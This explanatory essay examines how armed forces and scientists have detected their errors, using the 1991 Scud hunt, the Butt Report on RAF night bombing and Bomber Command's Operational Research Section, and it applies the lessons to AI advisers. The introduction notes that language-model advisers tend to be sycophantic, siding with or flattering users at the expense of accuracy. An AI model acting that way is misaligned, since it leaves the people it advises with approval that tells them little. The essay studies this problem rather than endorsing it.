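# How military and scientific organisations correct their errors and treat dissent, and what this implies for AI advisers

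## How an organisation finds out that it is wrong

After the Gulf War of 1991, British and American leaders announced that their forces had effectively neutralised the threat from Iraq's Scud missiles. Senior American officers credited special operations teams with destroying as many as a dozen mobile launchers. A year later the Pentagon conceded that it had no accurate count. According to the RAND study *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets* (2001), the Pentagon's survey of the air war found "no indisputable proof" that fixed-wing aircraft had destroyed any mobile launchers.

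In an organisation, error correction means discovering that a belief or practice is wrong and changing it. Armed forces and research organisations depend on it heavily because they act on beliefs about things they cannot easily see, such as where a bomb fell, what an enemy intends, or whether an experiment would give the same result twice. Historians, sociologists and management scholars have asked why some organisations discover their errors sooner than others. Armed forces and laboratories have tried many remedies, including independent checks on results, appointed critics and the repetition of published experiments. The subject now extends to AI advisers, which are AI systems that people consult when making a decision. Most are built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies, and they tend to be sycophantic, meaning that they side with or flatter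 the user at the expense of accuracy.

### The steps of correction

An organisation corrects an error in five steps: an outcome occurs, somebody records it, somebody reports it to the people in charge, they believe the report, and they change what the organisation does. Each step depends on the one before, so a single failure can leave the error in place, and the Scud hunt had problems at all five steps.

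An outcome helps test a belief only if it would have looked different had the belief been false. Iraq fired 33 extended-range Scuds in the first week of the air campaign, or 4.7 a day, and 55 in the remaining 36 days, or about 1.5 a day. That fall was consistent with either success or failure in the hunt for the launchers, though a commander could easily read it as proof that the hunt was working. Firings rose again in the last week of the war. After the first week, Iraq also fired at Israel from the western desert, where the special forces were searching, at roughly the same rate as it fired at the Arab states from the south, where they were not. The similar rates are much harder to reconcile with success, and they are a large part of why the RAND study concludes that the ground teams did not seriously reduce the threat.

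Recording failed for a simpler reason. Aircrews saw shapes on their sensors, and the Iraqis had put out convincing decoys. British teams on the ground sometimes inspected what the aircraft had hit. An officer from the American teams told RAND that his teams did not, because they feared Iraqi troops were nearby.

A count of strikes then went up the chain of command, where readers took it for a count of launchers. Aircrews reported hitting about 100 mobile launchers. Most of these, and possibly all, later appeared to have been decoys, other vehicles or objects that resembled a Scud to a sensor, according to the US Department of Defense's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents*. Time magazine reported that commanders publicly claimed to have knocked out 30 fixed and 16 mobile launchers. In the same war, the Defense Department and its contractors had spoken of one laser-guided bomb for each target, but the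 General Accounting Office, the US Congress's auditor, found that the air forces delivered an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions for every target they destroyed. In both cases the first figures came from people with a stake in them. The usual remedy is independent measurement, a record of results that does not depend on the people being judged. The Butt Report of 1941, for example, tested the claims of British bomber crews against photographs.

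People may also disbelieve a true report, sometimes with good reason. Iraq claimed that the coalition had not hit a single launcher. Iraq had a clear motive to lie, but a spokesman for the United Nations inspectors said he had no evidence to disprove its account of how it had disposed of its launchers. The inspectors also concluded that Iraq still had 62 complete missiles and, by one count, 19 mobile launchers after the war. By then the Pentagon accepted that the damage was less than it had thought.

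An organisation may correct a belief without changing its practice. When the count of destroyed launchers could no longer be supported, defenders of the missions argued instead that the patrols had kept Scud crews from deploying close enough to Israel to fire effectively. General Sir Peter de la Billière, the senior British commander, said so on television. They may have been partly right, since American intelligence analysts thought the operations had probably reduced the opportunities for several launchers to fire at once. But the argument also let them keep their verdict on the campaign after the evidence for it had gone. In any case, the correction came too late to affect the campaign, which had ended a year before officials began to doubt the figures in public.

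### Why war and research make correction hard

A shopkeeper who misprices bread learns of it within days, but generals and scientists often wait much longer to discover their errors. *Putting the individual in the context of the organization*, a 2023 review of research on decision-making, discusses an argument by the management scholars Daniel Levinthal and James March that learning from feedback is short-sighted, because results close by in time and place count for more than distant ones. By that argument, delay also weakens the lesson, and a flash on a cockpit display counts for more than a survey of the wreckage after the war.

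Some outcomes are also rare. A navy may fight only one large battle in a generation, which is too few to average. In *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) looked at how organisations draw lessons from such events, and found them balancing the need to agree on what happened with the need to be right about it. A staff college can teach an agreed account of a battle for decades even if it is wrong. March and his colleagues offer no method that guarantees agreement, valid knowledge or better performance.

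Secrecy reduces the number of people who can notice a mistake. A military unit that hides its operations from the enemy also hides them from most of its own side's analysts, and a laboratory that keeps its data private denies access to the rivals who have the strongest motive to check it.

People can also learn the wrong lesson with confidence when results are ambiguous. The organisational theorists Argyris and Schön give the example of managers who introduce a new policy, see profits rise and credit the policy, when in fact the market had improved. They call this "superstitious learning", a term they take from March, who explains that managers like to believe they are in control. They also borrow his term "competence trap" for an organisation that keeps using a familiar method because it once seemed to work. Researchers face the same ambiguity when an experiment fails, since the hypothesis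 may be false or the apparatus faulty.

In war, the enemy tries to make the feedback false, a problem that researchers studying nature do not face. Iraqi crews fired, drove off to prepared hiding places before aircraft arrived, and left decoys for the pilots. Once patrols were hunting their equipment, the crews began to move it in convoys of 10 to 20 vehicles, and the British patrols responded with ambushes. Levitt and March, in a 1988 review of research on organisational learning, argued that learning becomes harder when other organisations are adapting at the same time, because a lesson can go out of date while people are still absorbing it.

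### Dissent, disobedience and the choice of aim

People often have to correct an organisation's errors against somebody's wishes. A factual challenge is a claim, backed by evidence, that one of the organisation's beliefs is false. Dissent is open disagreement with a superior or a prevailing view. The two can overlap, but an analyst who files an unwelcome count makes a factual challenge, perhaps without opposing anyone, and an officer who objects to a plan as dishonourable dissents without disputing any fact. Neither is disobedience, which means refusing to carry out an order, so an officer can argue against an attack and then lead it without disobeying.

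In one incident in the Scud hunt, a factual challenge worked within minutes. At least two patrols of the British Special Air Service (SAS) chose to operate in Iraq on foot. One landed, concluded that the ground was too flat to hide in, and insisted that the helicopter take it out again. The other stayed and walked for several days, and the Iraqis captured most of its members. Two cases prove little, and luck may explain the difference. Still, the first patrol could see the evidence for itself and, by SAS tradition, was free to act on it, so it did not have to report the problem and wait for a decision.

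Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished two kinds of correction in a 1978 passage quoted in the reference article *Chris Argyris*. Single-loop learning lets an organisation carry on with its present policies or reach its present objectives. They compared it to a thermostat, which turns the heat on or off but cannot check whether the setting is right. Double-loop learning changes the organisation's underlying norms, policies or objectives.

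The SAS patrols are a clear case of single-loop learning, because the method of calling in air strikes improved while the aim of destroying launchers stayed the same. At first the patrols had no procedure for requesting a strike and had to reach pilots on an emergency radio frequency. Commanders then set up proper procedures and posted liaison officers to the air headquarters in Riyadh, though bombs still arrived 50 minutes or more after a patrol had identified a target.

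A double-loop question would have been whether destroying launchers was the right aim. Washington and London feared above all that Scud attacks would bring Israel into the war and drive the Arab states out of the coalition, and they had promised to send their best forces partly to reassure Israel. Israel stayed out, so the RAND study treats the hunt as a tactical failure that served a strategic purpose. This defence is stronger than de la Billière's because the governments had that purpose in mind before anyone knew the results. Changing the aim can be the most valuable correction an organisation makes, but it can also be a way to avoid admitting a mistake. Often the best way to tell is to check whether the aim changed before or after the results were known.

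Argyris thought double-loop learning was rare because people habitually protect themselves. He claimed that nearly everyone he studied tried to win, avoid embarrassment and leave awkward facts unstated, though most described their own conduct in the opposite terms when asked. Argyris or his associates did most of this research, which is a reason for some caution. If it is broadly right, asking a commander whether he welcomes criticism will reveal very little, and it would be better to find out what happened to the last person who criticised him.

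### What approval is worth

In a feedback-rich culture, decision-makers regularly receive results and objections that can change their decisions. In an affirmation-heavy culture, they mostly hear agreement, whether or not they are right. The sociologist Ron Westrum drew a related distinction between three kinds of organisation, and Geraghty reproduces his table of them in *Westrum's Organisational Cultural Typologies*. Organisations preoccupied with power "shoot" people who bring bad news and respond to failure by finding a scapegoat. Those preoccupied with rules neglect these messengers, while those preoccupied with performance train them and respond to failure with an inquiry. Neglect can silence people as thoroughly as anger, so an affirmation-heavy organisation may be a polite place to work. Westrum's scheme rests mostly on case studies, and there have been few systematic tests of it.

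The practical difference between the two cultures lies in how much a decision-maker learns from hearing "yes". The following example is illustrative and its figures are invented. A commander has a plan with a 60% chance of being sound and consults one adviser. A candid adviser approves 90% of sound plans and 20% of flawed ones. An affirming adviser approves 98% of sound plans and 90% of flawed ones. Over 1,000 such plans, 600 of them sound and 400 flawed, their answers would come out like this:

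| | Candid adviser | Affirming adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Approves a sound plan | 540 | 588 |
| Approves a flawed plan | 80 | 360 |
| Objects to a sound plan | 60 | 12 |
| Objects to a flawed plan | 320 | 40 |
| Share of approved plans that are sound | 87% | 62% |

Approval from the candid adviser raises the chance that the plan is sound from 60% to about 87% (540 out of 620). Approval from the affirming adviser raises it only to about 62% (588 out of 948), so the commander learns hardly anything from it. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, multiplies the odds that the plan is sound by the adviser's approval rate for sound plans divided by the approval rate for flawed ones. That ratio is 4.5 for the candid adviser (90% to 20%) and less than 1.1 for the affirming one (98% to 90%). The affirming adviser's objections are still well worth hearing, since 40 of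 the 52 concern flawed plans, but the adviser objects to only one flawed plan in ten.

Consulting more people of the same kind helps little. It would take approval from 18 affirming advisers, each judging the plan independently, to provide as much evidence as approval from one candid adviser. Staff officers who work in the same building and want the same promotions seldom judge independently, so the real number would be higher. Agreeing with the boss can also be sensible for a subordinate, as it is in economists' theory of "yes-men", so these officers need not be foolish or cowardly.

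Bad news is also lost as it passes up the chain of command. If it must pass through four levels, and each passes it on with a probability of 0.8, it has about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of reaching the top, even though each level holds back only one item in five. If the candid adviser is at the bottom of that chain, and an objection lost on the way looks like approval to the commander, then the approval he hears raises the chance that the plan is sound to only about 68%. With an equally candid adviser who spoke to him directly, it would be 87%.

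### What dissent costs

More dissent is not always better. The candid adviser in the table objects to 60 sound plans, the affirming one to 12. A commander who gave way to every objection would stop 280 more flawed plans with the candid adviser than with the affirming one, but would also lose 48 more sound plans. The candid adviser is still the better choice unless losing a sound plan does about six times as much harm as carrying out a flawed one. This advantage shrinks as the plans get better. If 95% of them were sound, the same adviser would object to 95 sound plans and 40 flawed ones in every 1,000, so about 70% of the objections would be mistaken. A commander who has heard many mistaken objections may well stop listening to the correct ones too.

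Objections also take time, and how much harm the delay does depends a good deal on when people are allowed to raise them. A Scud crew could leave its firing point within minutes, while an air strike called in by a patrol already took most of an hour. Arguing about whether a particular vehicle was a decoy would have delayed the strike further. A debate at headquarters a day later, about whether the running total of launchers destroyed included decoys, would not have delayed any strike and might have exposed the error during the war.

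Third, disagreement can weaken unity of action. March and his colleagues were right to treat agreement as a need in itself, because an army that carries out half of one plan and half of another may do worse than if it carried out either plan in full. Armed forces commonly let officers object until the commander decides, then require them to carry out the decision. This works only if the commander remains open to persuasion until then.

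## Checking claimed results: British bombing, 1941 to 1945

An adviser who is willing to object still needs evidence. For the first two years of the Second World War, RAF Bomber Command, which carried out Britain's air attacks on Germany, had very little evidence. Returning crews described what they had attacked and what damage they thought they had done, and headquarters combined these accounts and passed the result upwards. War History Online's *Revealing the Ineffectiveness of Early British Night-Bombing Raids* quotes a Cabinet briefing for the week of 17 to 24 July 1941, after raids on Frankfurt, Mannheim, Cologne and Hanover. Ministers were told that bombers had dropped over 670 tons of high explosive and that "a large proportion" had fallen in the target areas.

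### What crews could see

Airmen could make large, honest errors in counting enemy losses, even in daylight. On 18 December 1939 German fighters met 22 Wellington bombers near Wilhelmshaven in a cloudless sky, and only 10 of the bombers got home. The British estimated that their gunners had destroyed 12 fighters and probably damaged another 12 beyond repair. German records show the loss of two fighters by one account and four by another. The German pilots also overcounted, believing they had shot down 34 bombers, 12 more than had been there.

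The British explanations for the losses were as doubtful as the counts. Four days earlier, five of twelve Wellingtons had failed to return from a patrol in the same area. Bomber Command's staff blamed anti-aircraft guns, so they ordered the next formation to attack from at least 10,000 feet, where fighters caused most of the losses. Afterwards the group's report blamed pilots who had let their formations loosen, while the Germans thought the rigid formations had made their attacks easier. Neither British explanation challenged the pre-war belief that bombers flying close together could defend themselves. But nobody could dispute how many aircraft were missing, and Bomber Command stopped these patrols and became mainly a night force while some of its officers were still defending that belief.

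Night bombing gave no such clear signal, because a crew that bombed a field in the dark, believing it to be a factory, could come home safely and report a success. Some senior officers suspected that many crews were missing their targets. In October 1940 Sir Richard Peirse, who led Bomber Command, estimated that only one in three of the aircraft he sent on shorter flights attacked the primary target, and one in five on longer ones. The Air Ministry's own inquiries in April and June 1941 also found large errors. Yet on 9 July 1941 the Air Staff ordered moonlight attacks on nine railway targets in the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. It assumed that 90 bombers would reach the target each time and miss the aiming point by an average of 600 yards.

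### The Butt Report

By 1941 the RAF was fitting some bombers with cameras that took a picture when the crew released the bombs. A flare lit the ground, and interpreters at RAF Medmenham tried to match the picture to a map. Pilots disliked the camera because they had to fly level while it worked, but it gave headquarters a record of where the aircraft had been that did not depend on the crew's memory or hopes.

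Frederick Lindemann, later Lord Cherwell, was Winston Churchill's scientific adviser and doubted the claims. He asked to examine the photographs, and Sir Charles Portal, the Chief of the Air Staff, agreed. Lindemann gave the job to David Bensusan-Butt, a young economist on his staff, who finished it on 18 August 1941. Bomber Command supplied the photographs and operational summaries that Bensusan-Butt compared, but he did not report to it.

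Butt had 633 photographs, which he rounded to 650, so both numbers appear in histories. They came from about 100 raids on 48 targets in June and July, and from over 500 sorties (flights by a single aircraft), roughly a tenth of those flown in the period. He compared the place in each photograph with the crew's assigned target, and counted the aircraft as successful if it had come within five miles. Nearly half of the photographs had been taken at some moment other than the bombing. Butt kept them because he could still compare the place they showed with the navigator's calculated position, so his study tested navigation as much as bombing.

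The left-hand figures below are Butt's. The right-hand column is a rough conversion to all aircraft sent, and the next paragraphs explain it.

| | Within five miles, of aircraft recorded as attacking | Within five miles, of all aircraft sent (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| All targets | 1 in 3 | 22% |
| French ports | 2 in 3 | 44% |
| Germany | 1 in 4 | 17% |
| The Ruhr | 1 in 10 | 7% |
| Full moon | 2 in 5 | 27% |
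| No moon | 1 in 15 | 4% |

Accounts of the report disagree about its main result, mostly because they count different groups of aircraft. Butt's finding that "one in three" came within five miles of the target covers only aircraft that the RAF recorded as having attacked, as War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* points out. It leaves out aircraft that turned back, broke down or failed to find anything to bomb. Butt noted that the proportion would be a third lower if he counted every aircraft sent out, which makes it two-ninths (22%), or about one in five. War History Online mistakenly applies "one in five" to crews who said they had bombed successfully.

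Some accounts say that as few as 5% of all aircraft sent got within five miles of the target. That would require only about 15% of the aircraft sent to have been recorded as attacking, whereas Butt's correction implies about two-thirds. The 5% figure is close to the result for moonless nights and not far from the one for the Ruhr, so somebody may have mistaken the result in the worst conditions for the average. The right-hand column assumes that a third of the aircraft failed to attack in all conditions, though the true share must have varied. Only the first row of that column follows directly from Butt's correction.

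The standard for success was generous, since it covered everything within five miles of the target, an area of about 78.5 square miles (π × 5²). Butt pointed out that around any German town except Berlin, most of that area would be open country. Five miles is 8,800 yards, nearly fifteen times the average error that the July order had assumed.

### The air staff's objections

Peirse did not believe the report. He wrote that at such a rate his bombers could not have done the damage they were known to have done. Reconnaissance photographs of wrecked buildings in German ports confirmed some of that damage. But much of what headquarters believed it knew came from the crews' own reports, which Butt was testing. Peirse's own estimate the previous October had also been about as pessimistic as Butt's.

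Air Vice-Marshal Carr, who commanded one of the bomber groups, objected that a crew might have hit its target without bringing back a photograph of it. That objection is fair for any single crew, and Butt himself listed ways a picture could mislead: the aircraft might have been banking, the flare might have gone off late, and some photographs could not be matched to a map. These faults make individual results uncertain, but the claims as a whole could be right only if the faults had shifted most of the pictures several miles away from the target.

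Air Vice-Marshal Saundby, the senior staff officer at Bomber Command, made the most substantial criticism. He said that a tenth of the sorties was too small a sample, that the weather had been unusually poor, and that squadron commanders tended to give cameras to the crews they trusted least.

The size of the sample was not a serious weakness. Chance error depends mainly on the number of cases in a sample, and hardly at all on their share of the whole. If 500 sorties are independent and a third of them succeed, the usual margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way. But aircraft on the same raid shared the same weather and mistaken landmarks, so they were not fully independent. Counting the 100 raids as the cases instead widens the margin to about 9 points. The true figure could then lie anywhere between roughly 24% and 43%, and even 43% would have alarmed the Cabinet.

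The charge about cameras is more serious, because enlarging a biased sample does not remove the bias. Sir Arthur Harris, who took over Bomber Command in 1942, later said the opposite, that squadron commanders gave the cameras to their best crews. If Saundby was right, and crews without cameras were twice as likely to find the target, about 63% of all the aircraft that claimed to attack would have come within five miles of it. Even on that extreme assumption, more than a third would still have missed a circle of 78 square miles.

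Saundby's point about the weather could be tested only with data from other months. In October 1941 Bomber Command's new Operational Research Section finished a survey of the three months since July. It found that only 15% of bombs had fallen within five miles of the target. Butt had counted aircraft rather than bombs, so the comparison is not exact, but different people using different data had reached a result at least as bad. After the war, investigators concluded that 49% of the bombs dropped between May 1940 and May 1941 had landed in open country.

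### The first reaction

Cherwell told Churchill that the figures, even if inaccurate, were striking enough to prove how badly the bombers needed better navigation. This was the right way to treat a doubtful measurement, because the RAF would have to improve navigation whether the true proportion was a fifth or two-fifths. Churchill asked Portal for proposals, and by 11 September, 24 days after the date on the report, Portal had agreed. He thought the numbers might be "wide of the mark", but called the need to improve night bombing perhaps the greatest operational problem the air force faced.

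Until then the staff had worried mainly about aiming. But whether a crew could drop a bomb within 300 yards or 1,000 mattered little when the aircraft was five miles from the town, so the staff turned to radio aids, training and special crews to find and mark the target. These took time to arrive, and in the meantime the Air Staff also concluded that if bombers could not hit railway yards, they should attack whole towns.

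To work out how large a force this would need, the planners measured what German bombing had done to Britain. They built an "index of activity" for bombed towns, which combined physical damage with the effects of absent workers and the loss of gas, water and electricity. They calculated that a raid on Coventry of about one ton of bombs for every 800 inhabitants had cut activity by 63% the next morning, and that the town had taken 35 days to recover. They assumed that four or five such attacks in quick succession would do progressively more harm. The Air Staff concluded from this on 22 September that 4,000 bombers could destroy the 43 German towns with more than 100,000 people, and Portal argued that such a force might win the war in six months.

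The Butt Report had therefore corrected a belief about accuracy but left almost untouched the larger belief that bombing towns would break Germany. The planners had measurements for a single heavy raid, but only an assumption about the effect of repeated raids. The Air Staff had long expected to attack German towns once it had a bigger force, and the July order already mentioned morale as a target, so the change of aim was not simply an excuse. But the report brought the change forward without any new evidence that it would work. The policy led to a bitter dispute among British scientists in 1942.

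### The Operational Research Section

Operational research is the use of scientific and statistical methods to study military operations and advise commanders. The physicist Patrick Blackett had organised it for the navy, where ship and aircraft crews who dropped a depth charge near a U-boat tended to claim a sinking, and somebody impartial had to judge the evidence. Bomber Command set up its own operational research section in September 1941. By 1943 the section had about 30 scientists and students and as many members of the Women's Auxiliary Air Force, who interpreted photographs and did the calculations. According to one of the students, the women did most of the real work.

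The student was Freeman Dyson, later a well-known physicist, who joined in July 1943 at 19. His *A Failure of Intelligence* (2006) describes the Section from the inside. The Ministry of Aircraft Production employed the Section's scientists, so they were formally independent of the air force, but in practice their head depended a good deal on Harris's goodwill.

The Section made measurement a routine rather than a single inquiry. A catalogue of its papers, *Operational Research in R.A.F. Bomber Command*, lists monthly reports on losses and interceptions from April 1942, with a gap in the first half of 1943. Other papers dealt with weaknesses that Butt had admitted. One, from May 1943, examined how the centre of a night photograph related to where the bombs fell. Another, from October 1943, used photographs to estimate how an attack had spread across a town.

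Routine checking remained necessary because crews kept misjudging where they were. In March 1944, 795 aircraft set out for Nuremberg and the Germans destroyed 95 of them, Bomber Command's worst loss of the war. Most returning crews reported bombing Nuremberg, but later research found that about 120 aircraft had bombed somewhere else.

### Collisions in the dark

Bomber Command wanted its aircraft to fly in a dense stream because German radar could more easily single out a bomber flying alone. Crews tried to keep out of the stream because they feared collisions. They often saw another bomber come very close, and they almost never saw a fighter. Reuben Smeed, who ran the part of the Section that studied losses, thought fighters were the greater danger, but he had no evidence and told Dyson to find some.

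Dyson began with a formula that physicists use for colliding particles:

collision rate = density of bombers × average relative speed × collision area

The collision area is the area within which the centre of one aircraft must pass for it to hit the other. For two similar bombers, one above the other, it is about four times the area of a single bomber seen from above. They can touch when their centres are a whole wingspan apart, which is twice the distance from centre to wingtip, and doubling the distance quadruples the area. Dyson estimated the average vertical speed at 40 miles an hour, give or take a factor of two. The density of the stream was uncertain by a factor of ten, so the formula could only put an upper limit on the collision rate. With all three quantities set as high as he thought possible, collisions would destroy 1% of the bombers on an operation, against total losses of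 about 5%.

Dyson needed reliable cases to get a better figure for collisions. Crews over Germany often reported an explosion followed by two burning objects falling, and took this for a collision. Dyson thought most of these were single bombers breaking in half. He trusted only records of collisions over England and of damage to bombers that had collided over Germany and returned. He investigated each of the collisions over Germany himself, and excluded one between two light Mosquito bombers over Munich after a pilot admitted they had been in a mock dogfight. That left seven collisions between heavy bombers.

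In training flights over England, three collisions had been fatal for every one that the aircraft survived. If the ratio was the same over Germany, seven non-fatal collisions implied 21 fatal ones, which would have destroyed 42 aircraft. Bomber Command had flown about 60,000 sorties in dense streams since the heavy attacks began, so the implied loss rate from collisions was 42 ÷ 60,000, or 0.07%.

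Much of this calculation was rough. A damaged bomber had further to fly home from Germany than from an English training area, which would make fatal collisions over Germany more common than Dyson assumed. But a crew over Germany had good reason to try to get its aircraft home, while a crew over England might bale out. Dyson could measure neither effect, and ignored both because they worked in opposite directions. Seven is also a small number, and a process that averages seven cases could easily produce four or ten by chance.

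A rough estimate was enough. Collisions could account for even half of the 5% losses only if the estimate were too low by a factor of about 36, and Dyson was confident that it was right to within a factor of two. The crews had judged the risks by what they could see, which did not include the greater danger.

### Testing a warning radar

In another case, the crews judged their equipment more accurately than the people who supplied it. MONICA was a radar in the bomber's tail that squealed over the intercom when another aircraft came up behind. It raised so many false alarms that crews usually switched it off to talk to each other. Smeed asked Dyson to find out whether MONICA saved lives.

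Simply comparing the loss rate of all the bombers that carried MONICA with that of all those that did not would have been misleading. The RAF fitted the device more often to Halifaxes than to Lancasters, and Halifaxes usually suffered heavier losses. Bomber Command also tended to send Halifaxes on the less dangerous raids. A difference between the two rates could therefore have come from the aircraft or the targets rather than from MONICA.

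Dyson instead grouped the records by aircraft type and raid, such as Halifaxes over Bremen on one night or Lancasters over Berlin on another. For each group, he worked out how many aircraft with MONICA would have been lost if the device had no effect, and subtracted this from the number actually lost. Then he added up the differences.

The following numbers are invented. Each row is one type of aircraft on one raid.

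| | With MONICA: sent | With MONICA: lost | Without: sent | Without: lost | Expected losses with MONICA | Observed minus expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halifaxes | 150 | 12 | 50 | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| Lancasters | 50 | 3 | 150 | 5 | 2 | +1 |
| Total | 200 | 15 | 200 | 9 | 14 | +1 |

Across the Halifaxes and Lancasters combined, 7.5% of the bombers with MONICA were lost and 4.5% of those without, so the device appears to raise the danger by two-thirds. Much of this difference arises because MONICA was more common on the Halifaxes, which were lost more often. Of the 200 Halifaxes, 150 carried MONICA and 16 were lost. If the device made no difference, the expected number of losses among Halifaxes with MONICA is 150 × 16 ÷ 200 = 12, and 12 were lost. For Lancasters with MONICA, the expected number is 50 × 8 ÷ 200 = 2, and three were lost. In total, one more bomber with MONICA was lost than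 expected.

More data would not correct the simple comparison. If every Halifax had an 8% chance of being lost and every Lancaster a 4% chance, with or without MONICA, this mixture of aircraft would still produce a loss rate of 7% with MONICA and 5% without. Another thousand raids with the same mixture would only strengthen the false impression that MONICA increased losses.

One extra loss might be luck, so Dyson also calculated the variance, a measure of how much the count would vary if losses fell at random within a group. For a group of N aircraft, of which n carry the device and L are lost, the usual formula is:

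variance = n(N − n)L(N − L) ÷ [N²(N − 1)]

It gives about 2.8 for the Halifaxes and 1.4 for the Lancasters. The sum is 4.2, and its square root, about 2.1, is the size of a typical chance variation. A difference of +1 is well within that. Dyson's real total was also slightly above zero and smaller than the square root of its variance. He concluded that MONICA was statistically worthless and that the crews had been right to turn it off.

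The first conclusion is sounder than the second. Dyson compared aircraft with and without MONICA, but most crews that had the device had switched it off. His test therefore showed that fitting it in its existing form saved no detectable number of lives, but not what would have happened if crews had left it on or engineers had reduced the false alarms. This limitation mattered far more to an engineer deciding whether to improve the sets than to a commander deciding whether to fit more of the same ones.

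### Experience, and the guns nobody saw

Dyson used the same method to compare experienced crews with new ones. Bomber Command told its men that their chances would improve after the first few operations, and they believed it. Dyson found no improvement. If he was right, a crew was in as much danger on its last operation as on its first. Only about a quarter of crews survived a full tour of 30 operations at that time, which corresponds to a constant risk of 4.5% per operation.

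Grouping was essential here too, as one night in March 1942 shows. The Canadian 408 Squadron sent eight aircraft to lay mines off the German coast. All five new crews came back, and the three veteran crews were never heard from again. But the new crews had gone to the Frisian Islands and the veterans to the approaches to Wilhelmshaven, a naval base. Someone who compared the crews without accounting for their destinations might wrongly conclude that experience made a crew more likely to be lost.

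Dyson's finding about experience deserves less confidence than his estimate of collisions. He set out the collision figures step by step but gave no numbers for experience, so without figures from the Section's files, the claim rests on what he recalled more than sixty years later. Even within a single raid, commanders may have given the best crews the most dangerous tasks, which would hide some of the benefit of skill. The place to check the claim is *Operational Research in Bomber Command*, the history of the Section that its head, Basil Dickins, wrote in 1945, which has a chapter on investigations into bomber losses.

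Dyson blamed himself for not asking what the result meant. If skill did not help, whatever was destroying the bombers gave even a skilled crew no chance to escape or fire back. The cause, or a large part of it, was *Schräge Musik* ("crooked music"), a set of guns on German fighters that fired upwards at 60 degrees. A fighter could fly beneath a bomber, see it clearly against the night sky and shoot from where nobody on board could see it. Dyson believed that these guns destroyed thousands of bombers. The Section learned of them too late to do anything, and he called this its greatest failure.

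There had been other hints. Each week Smeed interviewed one or two airmen who had been shot down over occupied Europe and had returned to England. Most said they had seen no fighter and had no warning before cannon fire tore their aircraft apart. Some of the explosions that other crews took for collisions may have had the same cause. The Section never connected these hints, which were harder to recognise at the time because a fighter attacking from behind on a dark night could also have gone unseen.

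The Section's sources of evidence made this harder. It studied damage to bombers that returned, which left out every aircraft destroyed by the deadliest attacks. Only about 1% of the airmen shot down came back to be questioned. Its statistical methods were designed to answer questions that somebody had already thought to ask, such as whether MONICA worked. Comparing loss rates can show that a known device is useless, but it cannot identify an unknown one. To find an unknown device, the Section needed somebody to investigate a strange result in its own right. Dyson and Smeed did draw one practical conclusion, that the gun turrets were useless and should be removed, but their proposal was not adopted.

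Sometimes headquarters could not measure the results of its bombing. Between November 1943 and March 1944, Harris sent 16 heavy attacks against Berlin, expecting to knock Germany out of the war. Cloud covered the city for weeks on end, so reconnaissance aircraft could not bring back pictures showing how badly the bombing was going. Headquarters knew its losses by the next morning but knew almost nothing about its results. By Dyson's figures, the British lost 492 bombers and more than 3,000 men in the campaign, while Berlin's industrial output kept rising. As in December 1939, aircraft losses forced a change, and Harris gave up the campaign after a raid that lost 9% of the force.

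### The survey of the ruins

The *Aircraft Division Industry Report*, one of the American studies of bombed German industry, set a stricter standard for success than hitting the target. By that standard, a strategic attack succeeds only if the enemy loses many more hours of work than the attacker spends on it. Nobody could make that comparison with any certainty during the war. Photographs, agents and prisoners gave some idea of the damage to a factory, but its workers might have moved the machines or repaired them within a week.

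The United States Strategic Bombing Survey tried to establish on the ground what the bombing had achieved. Its investigators followed close behind the advancing armies because vital records might otherwise have been lost, and four of them were killed. They produced about 200 detailed reports. *United States Strategic Bombing Survey Reports* lists subjects including machine tools, the defeat of the German air force, bombing accuracy, public health and civilian morale. The survey was far broader than Butt's inquiry, and its investigators could visit places that he could judge only from the air, though not targets in Russian-held territory.

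The Survey concluded that Allied air power had been decisive in western Europe. It also found that German arms production had kept rising until mid-1944 despite the bombing, and that only about 20% of the bombs American crews aimed at precision targets had fallen within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. American "precision" bombing therefore usually missed, but it was not necessarily less accurate than British bombing in 1941, because the circle Butt used was about 700 times larger in area.

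Critics have questioned how independent the Survey was. Civilians led it, but they reported to the Secretary of War, and the American air force stood to gain from a favourable verdict because it hoped to become a separate service. This is a reason to be cautious about the word "decisive", which depends on a judgement about how the war would have gone without the bombers. It is a weaker reason to doubt the figures on production and accuracy, since the air force would probably not have chosen those figures to show its success.

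All this came too late to change the bombing of Germany, but before it finished its work, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey sent interim reports and suggestions to the people planning air operations against Japan.

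## Whether scientific advisers could contradict commanders

Basil Dickins, the head of the Operational Research Section, was responsible for telling Harris what it found. Dyson thought he was badly placed to do this compared with Patrick Blackett, who advised the navy. Blackett was a world-renowned physicist with a safe academic job, so he could threaten to resign if the admirals ignored him. He had also been a naval officer in the First World War, and the admirals respected him. Dickins was a career civil servant who could not threaten to resign, and Harris, by Dyson's account, had no respect for him. Dickins therefore gave Harris information rather than advice, and never seriously questioned his tactics or strategy.

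A job elsewhere protects an adviser who brings bad news, but it does not make a commander believe the news. Blackett's threat to resign could sway the admirals only because they wanted to keep him, and they would have been glad to see him go if they had thought him a fool.

Dyson was harsher. In *The people at Operations Research in Bomber Command*, an interview recorded in 1998, he called Dickins useless. He also said that the Section had no communication with Blackett, and he believed that Bomber Command's secrecy was aimed more at critics like him than at the Germans.

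Dyson gave an example in his 1979 memoir, *Disturbing the Universe*, extracts of which appear in 429sqn.ca's *Opinions from inside the Operational Research Section of Bomber Command*. He was in Dickins's office when a sergeant brought in a map of a recent attack on Frankfurt, which showed where the bombs had fallen and a three-mile circle around the aiming point. Dickins saw that few bombs had fallen inside the circle and told her to draw a five-mile one before the map went to Harris. A five-mile circle has nearly three times the area of a three-mile one, so the raid would look much better even though every bomb was plotted correctly. Dyson is the only witness, and published the story about 35 years later.

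### Gun turrets and escape hatches

Dyson and Smeed proposed removing the two gun turrets from each heavy bomber, which would have reduced the crew from seven to five. They expected the lighter, smoother aircraft to fly 50 miles an hour faster and spend much less time over Germany. Even if the bombers had flown no faster and just as many had been shot down, each loss would have endangered two fewer men, a reduction of 29%.

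The case for the turrets was that gunners might drive off a fighter, or at least see it in time for the pilot to turn away. Dyson and Smeed had good reason to think that this seldom happened. They had not shown that it never did, but Bomber Command could have tested this by removing the turrets from a few squadrons. At the usual loss rate of 5%, those squadrons would have lost about 50 aircraft in 1,000 sorties, give or take seven by chance. If they had lost only 30, the benefit of removing the turrets would have been hard to dispute.

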